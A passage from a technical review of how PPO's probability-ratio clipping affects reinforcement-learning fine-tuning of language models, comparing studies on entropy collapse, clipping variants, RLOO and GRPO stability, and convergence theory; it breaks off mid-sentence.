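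The argument that clipping suits rare but informative rewards has to be pieced together from several sources. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human feedback is sparse but usually very informative and accurate, and that this combination can make learning robust and efficient. It attributes these benefits to the feedback, not to clipping. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that PPO's objective allows data to be reused. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* comes closest to the whole argument, since it deals with rewards that stay at zero until the last token and credits clipping with keeping training stable.

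The same paper describes clipping as a restriction on how far the policy can diverge from the "original policy". In the paper's formula this is the old policy, though a reader could easily take it to mean the model from before reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training a model to solve competition mathematics with clipping but no KL penalty. The team dropped the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from where it started, and they saw no need to prevent that. If "a policy that already works" means the supervised model, its protection comes from the KL penalty rather than from clipping.

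### How much reuse the scores need

In RLHF, scores are easy to obtain because they come from a reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) notes that people couldn't give enough feedback before every round of optimisation. The main reason to reuse samples is therefore to save the computing time needed to generate text. The case for reuse is stronger where people score the behaviour directly, as they did with the robotic patient.

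Large runs may also reuse samples less than the argument suggests. In each round, the DAPO team sampled 8,192 responses (16 for each of 512 prompts) and took 16 gradient steps on minibatches of 512, so each response would have contributed to only one step. Clipping still matters in such a run because the policy changes with each step, which leaves the later minibatches slightly outdated. But it isn't correcting for repeated use of the same responses.

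### The reaction to a surprising score

Clipping acts on the probability ratio, regardless of the score. With the usual band from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with an advantage of +5 produces a larger gradient than one with an advantage of +1, so it may reach the edge sooner. For both tokens, though, the incentive to raise the ratio ends at 1.2. This limit is the same whether the +5 reflects a real insight or a rater's mistake.

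Clipping slows learning from an unexpected reward even when the reward is correct. At 20% per round, a token needs 22 rounds of positive advantage to rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5. The slow pace gives reasonable protection against isolated reward errors, because one error causes only a small increase that later rounds can undo, while a real improvement keeps getting high scores. It doesn't protect against a reward model that overrates the same phrase every time, because the phrase then becomes more likely at the same rate as if it deserved the high scores.

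Even a single unexpected reward can do more damage than the defence of clipping assumes, because clipping doesn't limit the size of any single gradient step. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) demonstrate this with a small problem in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*. The policy draws one number from a Gaussian distribution, and training adjusts the distribution's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The reward is 1 if the number lies between −1.0 and −0.8 and 0 otherwise, plus a little random noise.

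PPO's policy at first moved towards the rewarded interval and narrowed around it, but after about ten rounds it drifted away and the reward collapsed. The cause is the gradient of the Gaussian's log-probability with respect to its mean, which is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. A sample three standard deviations from the mean contributes $3/\sigma$, which becomes 20 times larger when $\sigma$ shrinks from 1 to 0.05. One such sample can then move a well-trained policy out of the rewarded interval. Clipping zeroes that sample's gradient after the move, but it doesn't bring the policy back. From its new position the narrow policy samples almost nothing except noise, so it has little chance of finding the reward again.

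Hsu and colleagues found two remedies that each worked alone. One replaced the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which weights the samples more evenly. The other replaced clipping with a KL penalty measured from the old policy, which produces a strong opposing gradient after a large jump.

### When the best action is rarely sampled

Hsu and colleagues also tested bandit problems, in which the policy makes a single choice and receives its reward immediately. The largest has 100 actions. Half of them give no reward, one gives an average reward of 1, and the others give about 0.5. A uniform initial policy picks the best action 1% of the time.

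Suppose the policy draws 64 samples. The chance that the best action is missing from all of them is $0.99^{64}$, or about 0.53. When it is missing, the actions with a reward of 0.5 look best, so the update raises their probabilities. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the best action's probability falls even though the policy never tried it, and it becomes less likely to appear in the next batch.

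Clipping applies to each mediocre action separately, so their combined probability can still rise quickly. The 49 mediocre actions start with a combined probability of 0.49. If each grows by 20% per round, they hold practically all the probability after four rounds. At the same rate, the best action would need 25 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.95.

The actual experiment drew 512 samples per round, so the first batch almost certainly contained the best action. But PPO processed those samples in minibatches of 32, and about 72% of these would not contain that action. The mediocre actions could therefore gain probability in most of the early steps, especially at the high learning rate of 0.1 that Hsu and colleagues chose to make failures appear quickly.

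With 100 actions, standard PPO got stuck on mediocre actions in about half of the runs. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduced the failures to 15%, while PPO with a reverse-KL penalty found the best action in all 20 runs. If the 15% also comes from 20 runs, the difference is three failures versus none, which could be partly luck. The difference at the original learning rate is much harder to explain by luck.

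"Reverse" refers to the direction of this penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$. If training solved each round's problem exactly, the new policy would be

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)\,e^{\eta \hat{A}(a)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The growth of an action depends on how good it is. The best action pays 0.5 more than a mediocre one, so with $\eta = 1$ each round multiplies its probability relative to theirs by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. Under clipping, the incentive ends at a ratio of 1.2 for both. If both reach that edge, the policy prefers the best action no more strongly than it did before.

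A KL penalty can't make the policy sample an action it has missed either. When Hsu and colleagues raised the number of actions to 1,000, PPO with a KL penalty succeeded in about 30% of runs and clipped PPO in fewer than 10%. A uniform policy that draws 512 samples from 1,000 actions misses the best one 60% of the time.

The team behind Truly PPO had found a similar problem a year earlier. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, analysed a bandit with three actions that pay 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In a simplified version of PPO, each round samples one action, moves it to the edge of the band, and splits the difference equally between the other two:

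| Sampled action | Chance | Change in the best action's probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.008 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.036 |
| Worst | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.004 |

On average, the best action's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.176. The mediocre action appears more often, and each time it does, the band allows a larger absolute increase in its probability. The sizes of the rewards don't affect the update in this simplified version, so the loss of 50 has the same effect as a loss of 1 would.

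Wang and colleagues then ran ordinary PPO on the three-action problem from random starting points. It settled on a worse action in 30% of runs, while plain policy gradient, which has no clipping, found the best one. They infer that clipping was the main cause. Each method had only ten runs, so the result supports the analysis but doesn't establish how often the failure happens.

### From toy problems to pretrained models

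The Gaussian failure doesn't carry over directly to language models. A language model chooses tokens through a softmax, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to each softmax input always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't grow without bound as the policy becomes more certain, as it did for the Gaussian policy. Clipping still doesn't limit the first step on a batch.

The bandit is a closer match. A language model's vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, far more than the 3 to 18 actions in the Atari games on which researchers often test PPO. But pretraining has already ruled out nearly all of them in any given context, so only a handful may be realistic choices. A pretrained model can start with a high probability on the best option, which makes the problem easier than the uniform bandit, or on a mediocre one, which makes it harder.

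Language models also generalise, so success on one prompt can raise the probability of a good approach on many others, whereas an action in a bandit gains probability only when the policy samples it. But an excellent response may depend on several unlikely choices in a row. If it takes three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, only one response in a thousand contains all three. The toy problems show how clipping can work against rare successes, but how often this happens in language models has to be measured separately.

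### Unlikely tokens in reasoning models

Most of these measurements come from training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. Researchers track the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability across tokens. Entropy is zero when the model always picks the same token. "Exploration collapse" means entropy drops early and the model stops trying alternatives.

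DAPO reports that entropy fell quickly in its first runs with PPO and with GRPO, a PPO variant that has no critic and scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Some groups of responses became nearly identical. The paper attributes this to the upper clipping limit, which leaves unlikely tokens little room to gain probability. As evidence, it reports that the tokens clipped at this limit had an average probability below 0.2.

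Clip-Higher raises the upper edge of the clipping range from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower edge at 0.8 because reducing it would let the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall towards zero. With this change, entropy stayed higher and the samples became more varied. Adding Clip-Higher to a run that already filtered out overlong responses raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 36% to 38%.

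Clip-Higher accounts for only two of the 20 percentage points by which the full DAPO recipe beat plain GRPO, a small gain on a test of 30 problems. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding prompts whose responses were all wrong or all right and sampling until the batch was full of prompts with mixed results. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts all fail with a probability of 0.85. GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The DAPO team added the changes one after another, so each gain depends on the changes before it. Still, the ranking suggests that getting informative samples into the batch matters at least as much as the width of the clipping band.

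In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured which tokens clipping affects. In a model with 3 billion parameters, about 20% of all clipping was upper-edge clipping of tokens with a probability below 0.2. With the standard band, this share reached 60% during the first 50 steps, as entropy collapsed.

BandPO replaces the fixed clipping band with one that depends on the token's probability under the old policy. It allows any ratio that a policy within a set KL divergence of the old one could reach. With the default limit of 0.05 nats, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.078, compared with 0.012 under the fixed band, and one with probability 0.8 can rise to about 0.905, compared with 0.96. Under BandPO, clipping of unlikely tokens at the upper edge fell almost to zero, and entropy ended at 0.2, compared with 0.02 for standard GRPO. The total amount of clipping was about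 the same in both, so entropy collapse seems to depend more on which tokens are clipped than on how many.

Li and colleagues compared average accuracy on three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Standard band | Clip-Higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

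Clip-Higher helped three of the four models. The gains are modest, but they fit the explanation that a fixed clipping band limits how much training can raise the probability of useful rare tokens.

Clip-Higher may only postpone the loss of entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of post-training, reports that it "bought real time" but failed when used alone. Higher entropy also isn't always better, because a policy can spread its probability over useless alternatives. In experiments by Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, entropy in a model with 8 billion parameters fell nearly to zero under GRPO but grew out of control under DAPO, which uses Clip-Higher. When the models had 128 attempts at each problem from the 2025 AIME, the GRPO model solved 53% and the DAPO model 40%.

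Cai and colleagues propose RIPO, which also widens the band for unlikely tokens. A token with old probability $p$ may move until

$$|\rho - 1| = \sqrt{\delta / p}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability ratio and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region. On seven mathematics competitions, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 38.5% with RIPO, 30.6% with DAPO and 28.5% with GRPO. RIPO's entropy fell at first and then settled at a moderate level.

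The paper attributes RIPO's success partly to tighter limits on likely tokens. The limits are tighter in its worked example, where $\delta$ is 0.02 and a token with probability 0.8 can rise only to about 0.93. But the main experiments used a $\delta$ of 0.05. At that setting, $\sqrt{0.05/p}$ is never less than 0.22, so RIPO's band is wider than PPO's for every token. The extra room for unlikely tokens is a better explanation of the gain. Li and colleagues did find some benefit from restraining likely tokens, because average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points in all four models when they loosened only that part of BandPO's band.

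Making the upper clipping limit much looser than the lower one is also harmful. When Cai and colleagues did this in RIPO, entropy exploded, the reward dropped suddenly, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from about 44% to below 29%.

The RIPO paper also tests its band in PPO with a critic, on the easier school problems in GSM8K. With the standard band, the entropy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to nearly zero, but the model still answered 79.2% of the problems correctly. RIPO's band raised this to 81.6%. Exploration collapse may do little harm when the model already succeeds often and much more when success is rare, although the two sets of experiments also differ in their models and algorithms.

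### What changes with preference rewards

The limit on unlikely tokens doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies when a reward model supplies the scores. Li and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Park and colleagues, who found that clipping at the upper edge lowers entropy and clipping at the lower edge raises it. With a symmetric band, the first effect is larger, even when the rewards are purely random. Random rewards carry no information about which responses are good, so the update rule itself must cause the drop in entropy.

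RLHF has a counterweight that many reasoning runs lack. Both the DAPO team and Cai and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which can be split into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = H(\pi_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

The first part, $H$, is the policy's entropy, so the KL penalty includes an entropy bonus along with an incentive to write text that is likely under the reference policy. Entropy should therefore fall more slowly with this penalty than it did in these experiments.

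Preference scores are also finer-grained than right-or-wrong verdicts. Sixteen mediocre replies will usually get 16 different scores, so the batch provides a training signal even when no reply is excellent. But this brings back the problem of the bandit, in which the policy shifts toward the better mediocre options and stops exploring for a rare excellent one.

Raising the upper clipping limit is also riskier when the reward can be wrong. If a checker confirms that an unusual solution is correct, we usually want the probabilities of its tokens to rise faster. But a reward model may give an unusual reply a high score either because the reply is excellent or because it is unlike anything in the training comparisons, and a higher limit would reinforce the reply faster in both cases. The slow growth of unlikely tokens holds back a reasoning model, but in RLHF it could be useful protection against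 reward model errors. The DAPO, BandPO and RIPO experiments didn't use a learned reward model, so they can't show whether the benefit or the harm of a higher limit would be larger in RLHF.

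## Does clipping stabilise the training of language models?

Whether clipping stabilises training depends on the run. In preference training with a KL penalty, one team removed clipping and lost nothing. In training against an answer checker with no KL penalty, another team found that removing it made the runs unstable. Experiments so far explain only part of the difference. "Stable" here means only that training doesn't collapse, whether or not people would confirm the gains.

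### Removing clipping from preference training

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that the problem clipping addresses is mostly absent from RLHF. Researchers developed PPO on tasks where the policy starts from random weights, so early updates can be large and noisy. In RLHF, the policy has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so it puts most of the probability on a few tokens. In the team's fine-tuned Llama model, the most likely token held about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary held more than 90%.

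To test the argument, they trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data, using a reward model. Removing clipping from both the policy and the critic made no meaningful difference to the reward. They then removed the probability ratio as well, which turns PPO into plain policy gradient, and the reward rose slightly. Across all model and dataset combinations, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. By comparison, more than 30% of ratios had fallen outside the clipping range on several simulated robots.

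The 5% figure may understate how often clipping acts, because the team took only two gradient steps on each batch and clipping can't act on the first. If the average covers both steps, the share on the second could be close to 10%. That is still low, partly because the learning rate was $10^{-6}$ and a KL penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.10 (0.03 for summaries) kept the policy near the reference. A run with a higher learning rate or many passes over each batch could give quite different results.

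Ahmadian and colleagues also tested generalized advantage estimation, another part of PPO meant to stabilise training. Its parameter $\lambda$ sets how far an advantage relies on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage depends on the critic's estimate one token ahead, which reduces random variation but passes on the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, it uses the rewards that actually followed, and the critic serves only as a baseline. The team tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on the HH data, and the reward rose with each increase. In that setting, the harm from the critic's errors apparently outweighed the benefit of less random variation.

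### How good was the PPO baseline?

If neither clipping nor the critic is doing much, a simpler algorithm should work as well as PPO. The main candidate in the study was REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO gives the first an advantage of 2 − 0.67 = 1.33, where 0.67 is the mean of the other three scores. It uses no critic, probability ratio or clipping, and treats the whole response as one action.

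Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each model's replies with reference texts from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. Plain policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio. REINFORCE is like RLOO but samples one reply per prompt and uses the running average of past rewards as its baseline.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | HH dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | HH dialogue, Llama-7B |
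|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. At most part of that gap can be due to clipping, because RLOO also changes the baseline and draws more responses per prompt. Even plain policy gradient differs from PPO in more than clipping. The test that removed only clipping is better evidence, and there the removal did no harm but brought no large gain.

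PPO may also not have been at its best in this study. With Llama on the HH data, its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, perhaps a dozen words, while those from plain policy gradient averaged 39 tokens and those from RLOO about 60. A judge asked which reply is more helpful will seldom pick one that short. PPO trailed by 32 points on this same pairing of model and data, which the team also used to test the removal of clipping and the values of $\lambda$.

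The team also tried few learning rates, two for PPO and three for RLOO. The lowest worked best for every method, so an even lower one might have been better. In the TL;DR reproduction, a PPO policy of the same size won nearly 80% of comparisons on the same summarising task. The judge there was GPT-3.5, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but PPO can probably do better than 67.6%.

A badly tuned baseline can exaggerate RLOO's lead, but it doesn't make clipping more important. More seriously for this topic, the study measured success with the reward model and GPT-4, used no human judges, and did not examine over-optimisation. It shows that training without clipping proceeds smoothly and scores well, but not whether people would agree with the scores.

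### Removing clipping when a program checks the answer

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a different result with GRPO in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. A program checks the answer.

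Their experiment separates two jobs that the ratio does. Differentiating the clipped objective for one token gives

$$\nabla L_t = \mathbf{1}_{\text{active}} \cdot \hat{A}_t \cdot \rho_t \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The factor $\rho_t$ corrects for data that came from the old policy. The factor $\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}$ applies the clipping, and equals 0 for a token whose gradient is switched off and 1 otherwise. One can remove either factor and keep the other.

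With two updates per batch, removing the correction had almost no effect on stability over 300 steps. The same was true for three variants of GRPO, including DAPO. Removing clipping but keeping the correction made GRPO markedly unstable. The two teams therefore agree that the correction can be dropped when there are few updates per batch, but they disagree about clipping.

Dr. GRPO was the exception. After 300 steps, its final reward was 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates per sample. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, GRPO's division raises that response's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6.

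That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its steps and would cancel most of the effect of doubling every advantage. The division also changes how much prompts count relative to each other. Measured by the sum of absolute advantages, a prompt with one success in eight counts for 44% as much as a prompt with four successes under Dr. GRPO, and 66% as much under GRPO. Groups with mostly failures or mostly successes therefore have more relative influence on the model under GRPO, and clipping may limit that influence.

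### Collapse with only one update per batch

The more surprising experiment used a single update per batch. This should be the safest way to train, since the data always come from the current policy. It also means that clipping never takes effect, because the probability ratios stay at 1.

GRPO improved at first under this regime, then collapsed within an 800-step run, while the policy moved far from the reference model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's performance on mathematical reasoning also fell sharply late in training. On Countdown, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent the collapse, and the reward crashed to zero around step 900.

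The usual reason for clipping is that old data become misleading as the policy changes. That can't explain this result, because the data were fresh at every step. If clipping was preventing collapse in the two-update runs, it must have done so by limiting updates in general, discarding the gradients of tokens whose probabilities were changing fast.

Zhang and colleagues think that the damage comes from responses the model is already very sure of. They prove that moving a token's probability from $p$ by a small amount $d$ costs a KL divergence of at least about

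$$\frac{d^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

At $p = 0.95$, a change of one percentage point counts for about five times as much as at $p = 0.5$. Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) addresses this by dropping any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, or a geometric mean probability above about 0.86. The gate depends only on the current policy, so it works even with one update per batch, and training remained stable in that setting.

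The control runs support part of the diagnosis. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so using less data doesn't explain the benefit. Dropping only the confident responses with positive advantages also led to collapse. The confident failures therefore seem to matter too, perhaps because penalising a whole response also penalises its correct steps. LGPO is sensitive to its threshold. A looser threshold let training collapse early, and a tighter one slowed learning and still ended in instability. The tests covered only models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

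### What could reconcile the two findings

Ahmadian and colleagues explain their result by the strong starting point that pretraining provides. That can't be enough by itself, because the Qwen models in the second study were also pretrained, and one of them had been tuned to follow instructions. Several other differences remain:

| Difference | Preference study | Checker study | Evidence that it matters |
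|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.03 or 0.10 | None in the main runs | Partial: 0.001 didn't prevent collapse, but a strong penalty stabilised a related method |
| Advantage scaling | No division by a group's deviation | Division in GRPO | Tested for 300 steps: without division, clipping wasn't needed |
| Source of reward | Reward model | Program | Not tested separately |
| Length of run | 393 or 600 steps for Pythia | 300 to 800 steps | Partial: on-policy collapse appeared late |
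| Updates per batch | Two | Two, or one | Can't explain the main conflict, since both used two |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | Same value, though models and batches differ |

The evidence is strongest for the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried a loss modelled on GPG, an algorithm with neither ratio nor clipping, which makes the loss similar to RLOO. Without a KL penalty, training collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both runs, and a sufficiently strong penalty stabilised it. All the RLOO runs in the preference study had such a penalty. The coefficients can't be compared directly, because one team subtracted the penalty from a reward model's score and the other added it to a loss with rescaled advantages. But the penalty probably provided some of the stability in the preference study that clipping provides in GRPO.

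A third study weakens the idea that preference training needs the KL penalty to avoid collapse. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B against a reward model, using RLOO's advantages inside the clipped objective. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 21.8 with the KL penalty and 22.1 without it. Scores on a second conversation test also hardly changed. Both of these runs used clipping. A run with neither clipping nor the KL penalty scored 22.5, but it had a penalty on the ratio instead. None of the three teams reports a preference run with neither a KL penalty nor any limit on the ratio. Such a run would show whether the source of the reward matters.

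A run that looks stable at 300 steps may collapse at 800, so the Dr. GRPO result in particular may not hold in a longer run. Preference training often stops early for reasons other than instability, before a slow instability would have time to appear.

### Many updates and many passes are different things

Reports also seem to conflict on how much data reuse clipping can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues trained GRPO with clipping at 8 and 16 updates per batch, and every run stayed stable over 400 and 800 steps. Çağatan and colleagues also used clipping, but found that GRPO became unstable at about 8 "iterations" and collapsed by 16 in most configurations.

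Much of the conflict arises because the two studies count different things. Zhang and colleagues split each batch into separate minibatches, so each response is used once in 16 updates, and the last minibatches are 15 updates old. In the runs that collapsed, Çağatan and colleagues trained on the same responses up to 16 times. Repeated passes push the same tokens in the same direction, and the robotics experiments showed that clipping can't fully hold them back. As Çağatan and colleagues increased the number of passes, the share of clipped tokens rose, and eventually the reward collapsed.

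This test is relevant to anyone who uses PPO because scored responses are scarce, and clipping failed to stabilise training in most configurations. The one or two passes common in RLHF are a much easier test. The two studies also used different models, tasks and software, so the number of passes may not fully explain their different results.

### Replacing the clip with something else

Çağatan and colleagues' Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) applies Xie and colleagues' quadratic penalty, which pushes the ratio back towards the band, to language models. CFPO gained reward more slowly than GRPO at first but reached comparable levels, and it remained stable through more passes over the same data. CFPO and GRPO are identical with one pass and one update per batch, so CFPO does not prevent the on-policy collapse described above.

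The preference runs bear more directly on whether gains are confirmed. The table compares the starting model, a model trained with clipped RLOO and one trained with CFPO. Both training runs included the usual KL penalty. AlpacaEval compares a model's replies with those of another model, and its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias towards long answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

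| Model | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| Clipped RLOO | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
| CFPO | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |

Clipped RLOO's raw win rate rose fivefold, but most of that gain disappeared after adjustment for length, and the model became noticeably worse at following instructions. Training did not collapse, but the model had partly learned to write longer responses. CFPO kept more of its gain and lost less elsewhere. It also changes the policy more slowly, so some of its advantage may come from changing it less overall, which a lower learning rate might also achieve.

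Under a different kind of heavy reuse, with 16 updates per batch on Countdown, LGPO reached a final reward of 0.76, against 0.66 for GRPO with clipping. Combining LGPO's gate with clipping gave 0.70, so clipping seems to have held learning back there once another safeguard was in place. LGPO excluded about 25% of all training tokens, against 1.6% for a clipped method in the same setting. Nearly half of the tokens LGPO excluded had an advantage of zero, so the model would have learned nothing from them anyway.

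### When the ratio misreports the change

Clipping acts only on the probability ratio that the software computes, and in large training systems this ratio can be wrong for reasons unrelated to learning.

Systems that train language models with PPO usually run one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Suppose the generating program gives a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the training program gives it 0.013. The ratio is then 1.3 before the policy has changed. If the token has a positive advantage, clipping at the common limit of 1.2 removes its contribution to the policy gradient.

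A common solution is to have the training program recompute the old policy's probabilities. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, as it should, but it no longer reflects the slightly different distribution that the token came from. According to Zhang and colleagues, this extra pass takes about 15% of the computation in each step, and LGPO cut the time for one epoch from 3.37 hours to 2.85 by avoiding it. They also mention truncated importance sampling, which weights each sample by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, up to a cap, and work by other engineers who rewrote the low-level code so that both programs produce identical numbers.

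The mismatch may have contributed to the collapse with one update per batch. That training was nominally on-policy, but the mismatch made it slightly off-policy in a way that clipping couldn't detect. The experiments don't rule this out, but the mismatch alone can't have caused the collapse, since LGPO remained stable on the same training software.

Asynchronous training adds a larger discrepancy. To keep the hardware busy, one group of machines generates responses while another updates the policy, so a response may come from a version several updates old. If the software compares the current policy with that older version, many ratios already differ from 1 when the response is first used. A token with a positive advantage that has already become 25% more likely is then clipped and contributes nothing to the update. If the software compares the current policy with a more recent copy, the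 ratios are closer to 1, but the data are still stale. Zhang and colleagues expect their own gate to degrade when training is strongly off-policy, and point to methods that drop the ratio and rely on a KL penalty instead.

PPO clips the ratio for each token separately, although the score belongs to the whole response, so clipping doesn't directly limit how much the response's probability changes. If every token in a 100-token response has a ratio of 1.1, none is clipped, but the whole response becomes $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000, times as likely. If one token has a ratio of 1.5 and the others stay at 1, that token is clipped even though the response is only 1.5 times as likely as before.

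Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, clips a single ratio for the whole response. This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so long responses don't automatically exceed the limit. The mean is 1.1 in the first example and 1.004 in the second. Clipping the whole response makes sense because the score is also given to the whole response, but an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.5 and the other half a ratio of 0.67, the mean is about 1. Qi and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, drop ratio clipping and estimate the divergence between the two policies directly, which addresses the underlying weakness because the ratio was only a substitute for that divergence.

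### A convergence guarantee that assumes the stability

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask what can be proved about PPO-style training. Neither gives clipping the main credit for stability.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the policy and the critic together in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. This is harder than studying each alone, because the critic's errors distort the policy's updates, and every change in the policy changes the critic's target. They prove that, on average over training, the gradient of the expected reward becomes small and the critic stays close to its moving target, apart from certain remaining errors. A small gradient means that the policy has nearly stopped improving, though a better policy may exist.

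Under a suitable schedule of step sizes and batch sizes, the bound on both errors shrinks in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$ after $T$ updates, so halving the bound takes almost six times as many updates. The proof needs strong conditions:

- The critic must be able to represent the true values exactly, and its loss must be well behaved near the solution.
- Advantages must be bounded, and the software must not normalise them.
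- Every relevant action must keep a minimum probability.
- The average KL divergence from the old policy must stay below a limit $\kappa$ throughout each round.

The last condition is the important one here. Su and colleagues assume that the policy stays near the old one; they don't derive it from clipping. In their bound, clipping appears as a source of error, through a term proportional to

$$\kappa\left(1 + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

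where $\epsilon$ is the half-width of the band. Narrowing the band from 0.2 to 0.1 makes this term more than three times larger if $\kappa$ stays the same. A narrower band isn't automatically safer, then, because it discards more of the gradient. This is an upper limit on the error, though, and the actual distortion needn't follow it.

The bound may also explain the result with $\lambda$. When $\lambda = 1$, the critic's errors drop out of the bound on the policy, and the feedback loop between critic and policy disappears. For a response of 53 tokens without discounting, the factor on the critic's error is 0.93 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and zero at $\lambda = 1$. A value close to 1 may therefore leave most of the policy bound's dependence on the critic in place.

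According to the paper, the theorem doesn't cover unrestricted neural networks. Even if it did, the bound would be of little use for language models. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the least likely token has a probability of at most 1 in 32,000. If every token counts as relevant, one term in the bound contains a value of at least 32,000 squared, or about a billion, unless someone can verify a smaller limit on the ratios.

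### Why resetting the reference can help

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask whether training preserves the abilities that a model already has. They measure this by coverage, the expected number of tries the policy needs to produce a best response:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. A model that finds one in a thousand tries has a coverage of 1,000, and smaller numbers are better.

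Their first theorem constructs a problem in which the starting model needs at most six tries to find the best response. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, nevertheless makes that response exponentially unlikely, even as the average reward rises, and recovering takes exponentially many steps. PPO got stuck in the bandit problems partly because of unlucky samples, but this failure occurs even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it at any strength that still lets training succeed.

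A small invented example shows the mechanism. A model gives the best response with probability 0.15, a good one with 0.70 and a useless one with 0.15. Their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, so the average reward is 0.78. The gradient changes each response's score in the softmax by its probability times its reward relative to the average:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
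| Best | 0.15 | 1.0 | +0.033 |
| Good | 0.70 | 0.9 | +0.084 |
| Useless | 0.15 | 0.0 | −0.117 |

The good response gets a larger update than the best one because it is more common. After a small step, the average reward is higher, but the best response is slightly less likely than before. The effect is small and soon reverses in this example, but the theorem's construction makes it extreme.

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to reset the reference policy repeatedly to the latest policy and to apply a strong KL penalty towards it. Each stretch of training then has a nearby target,

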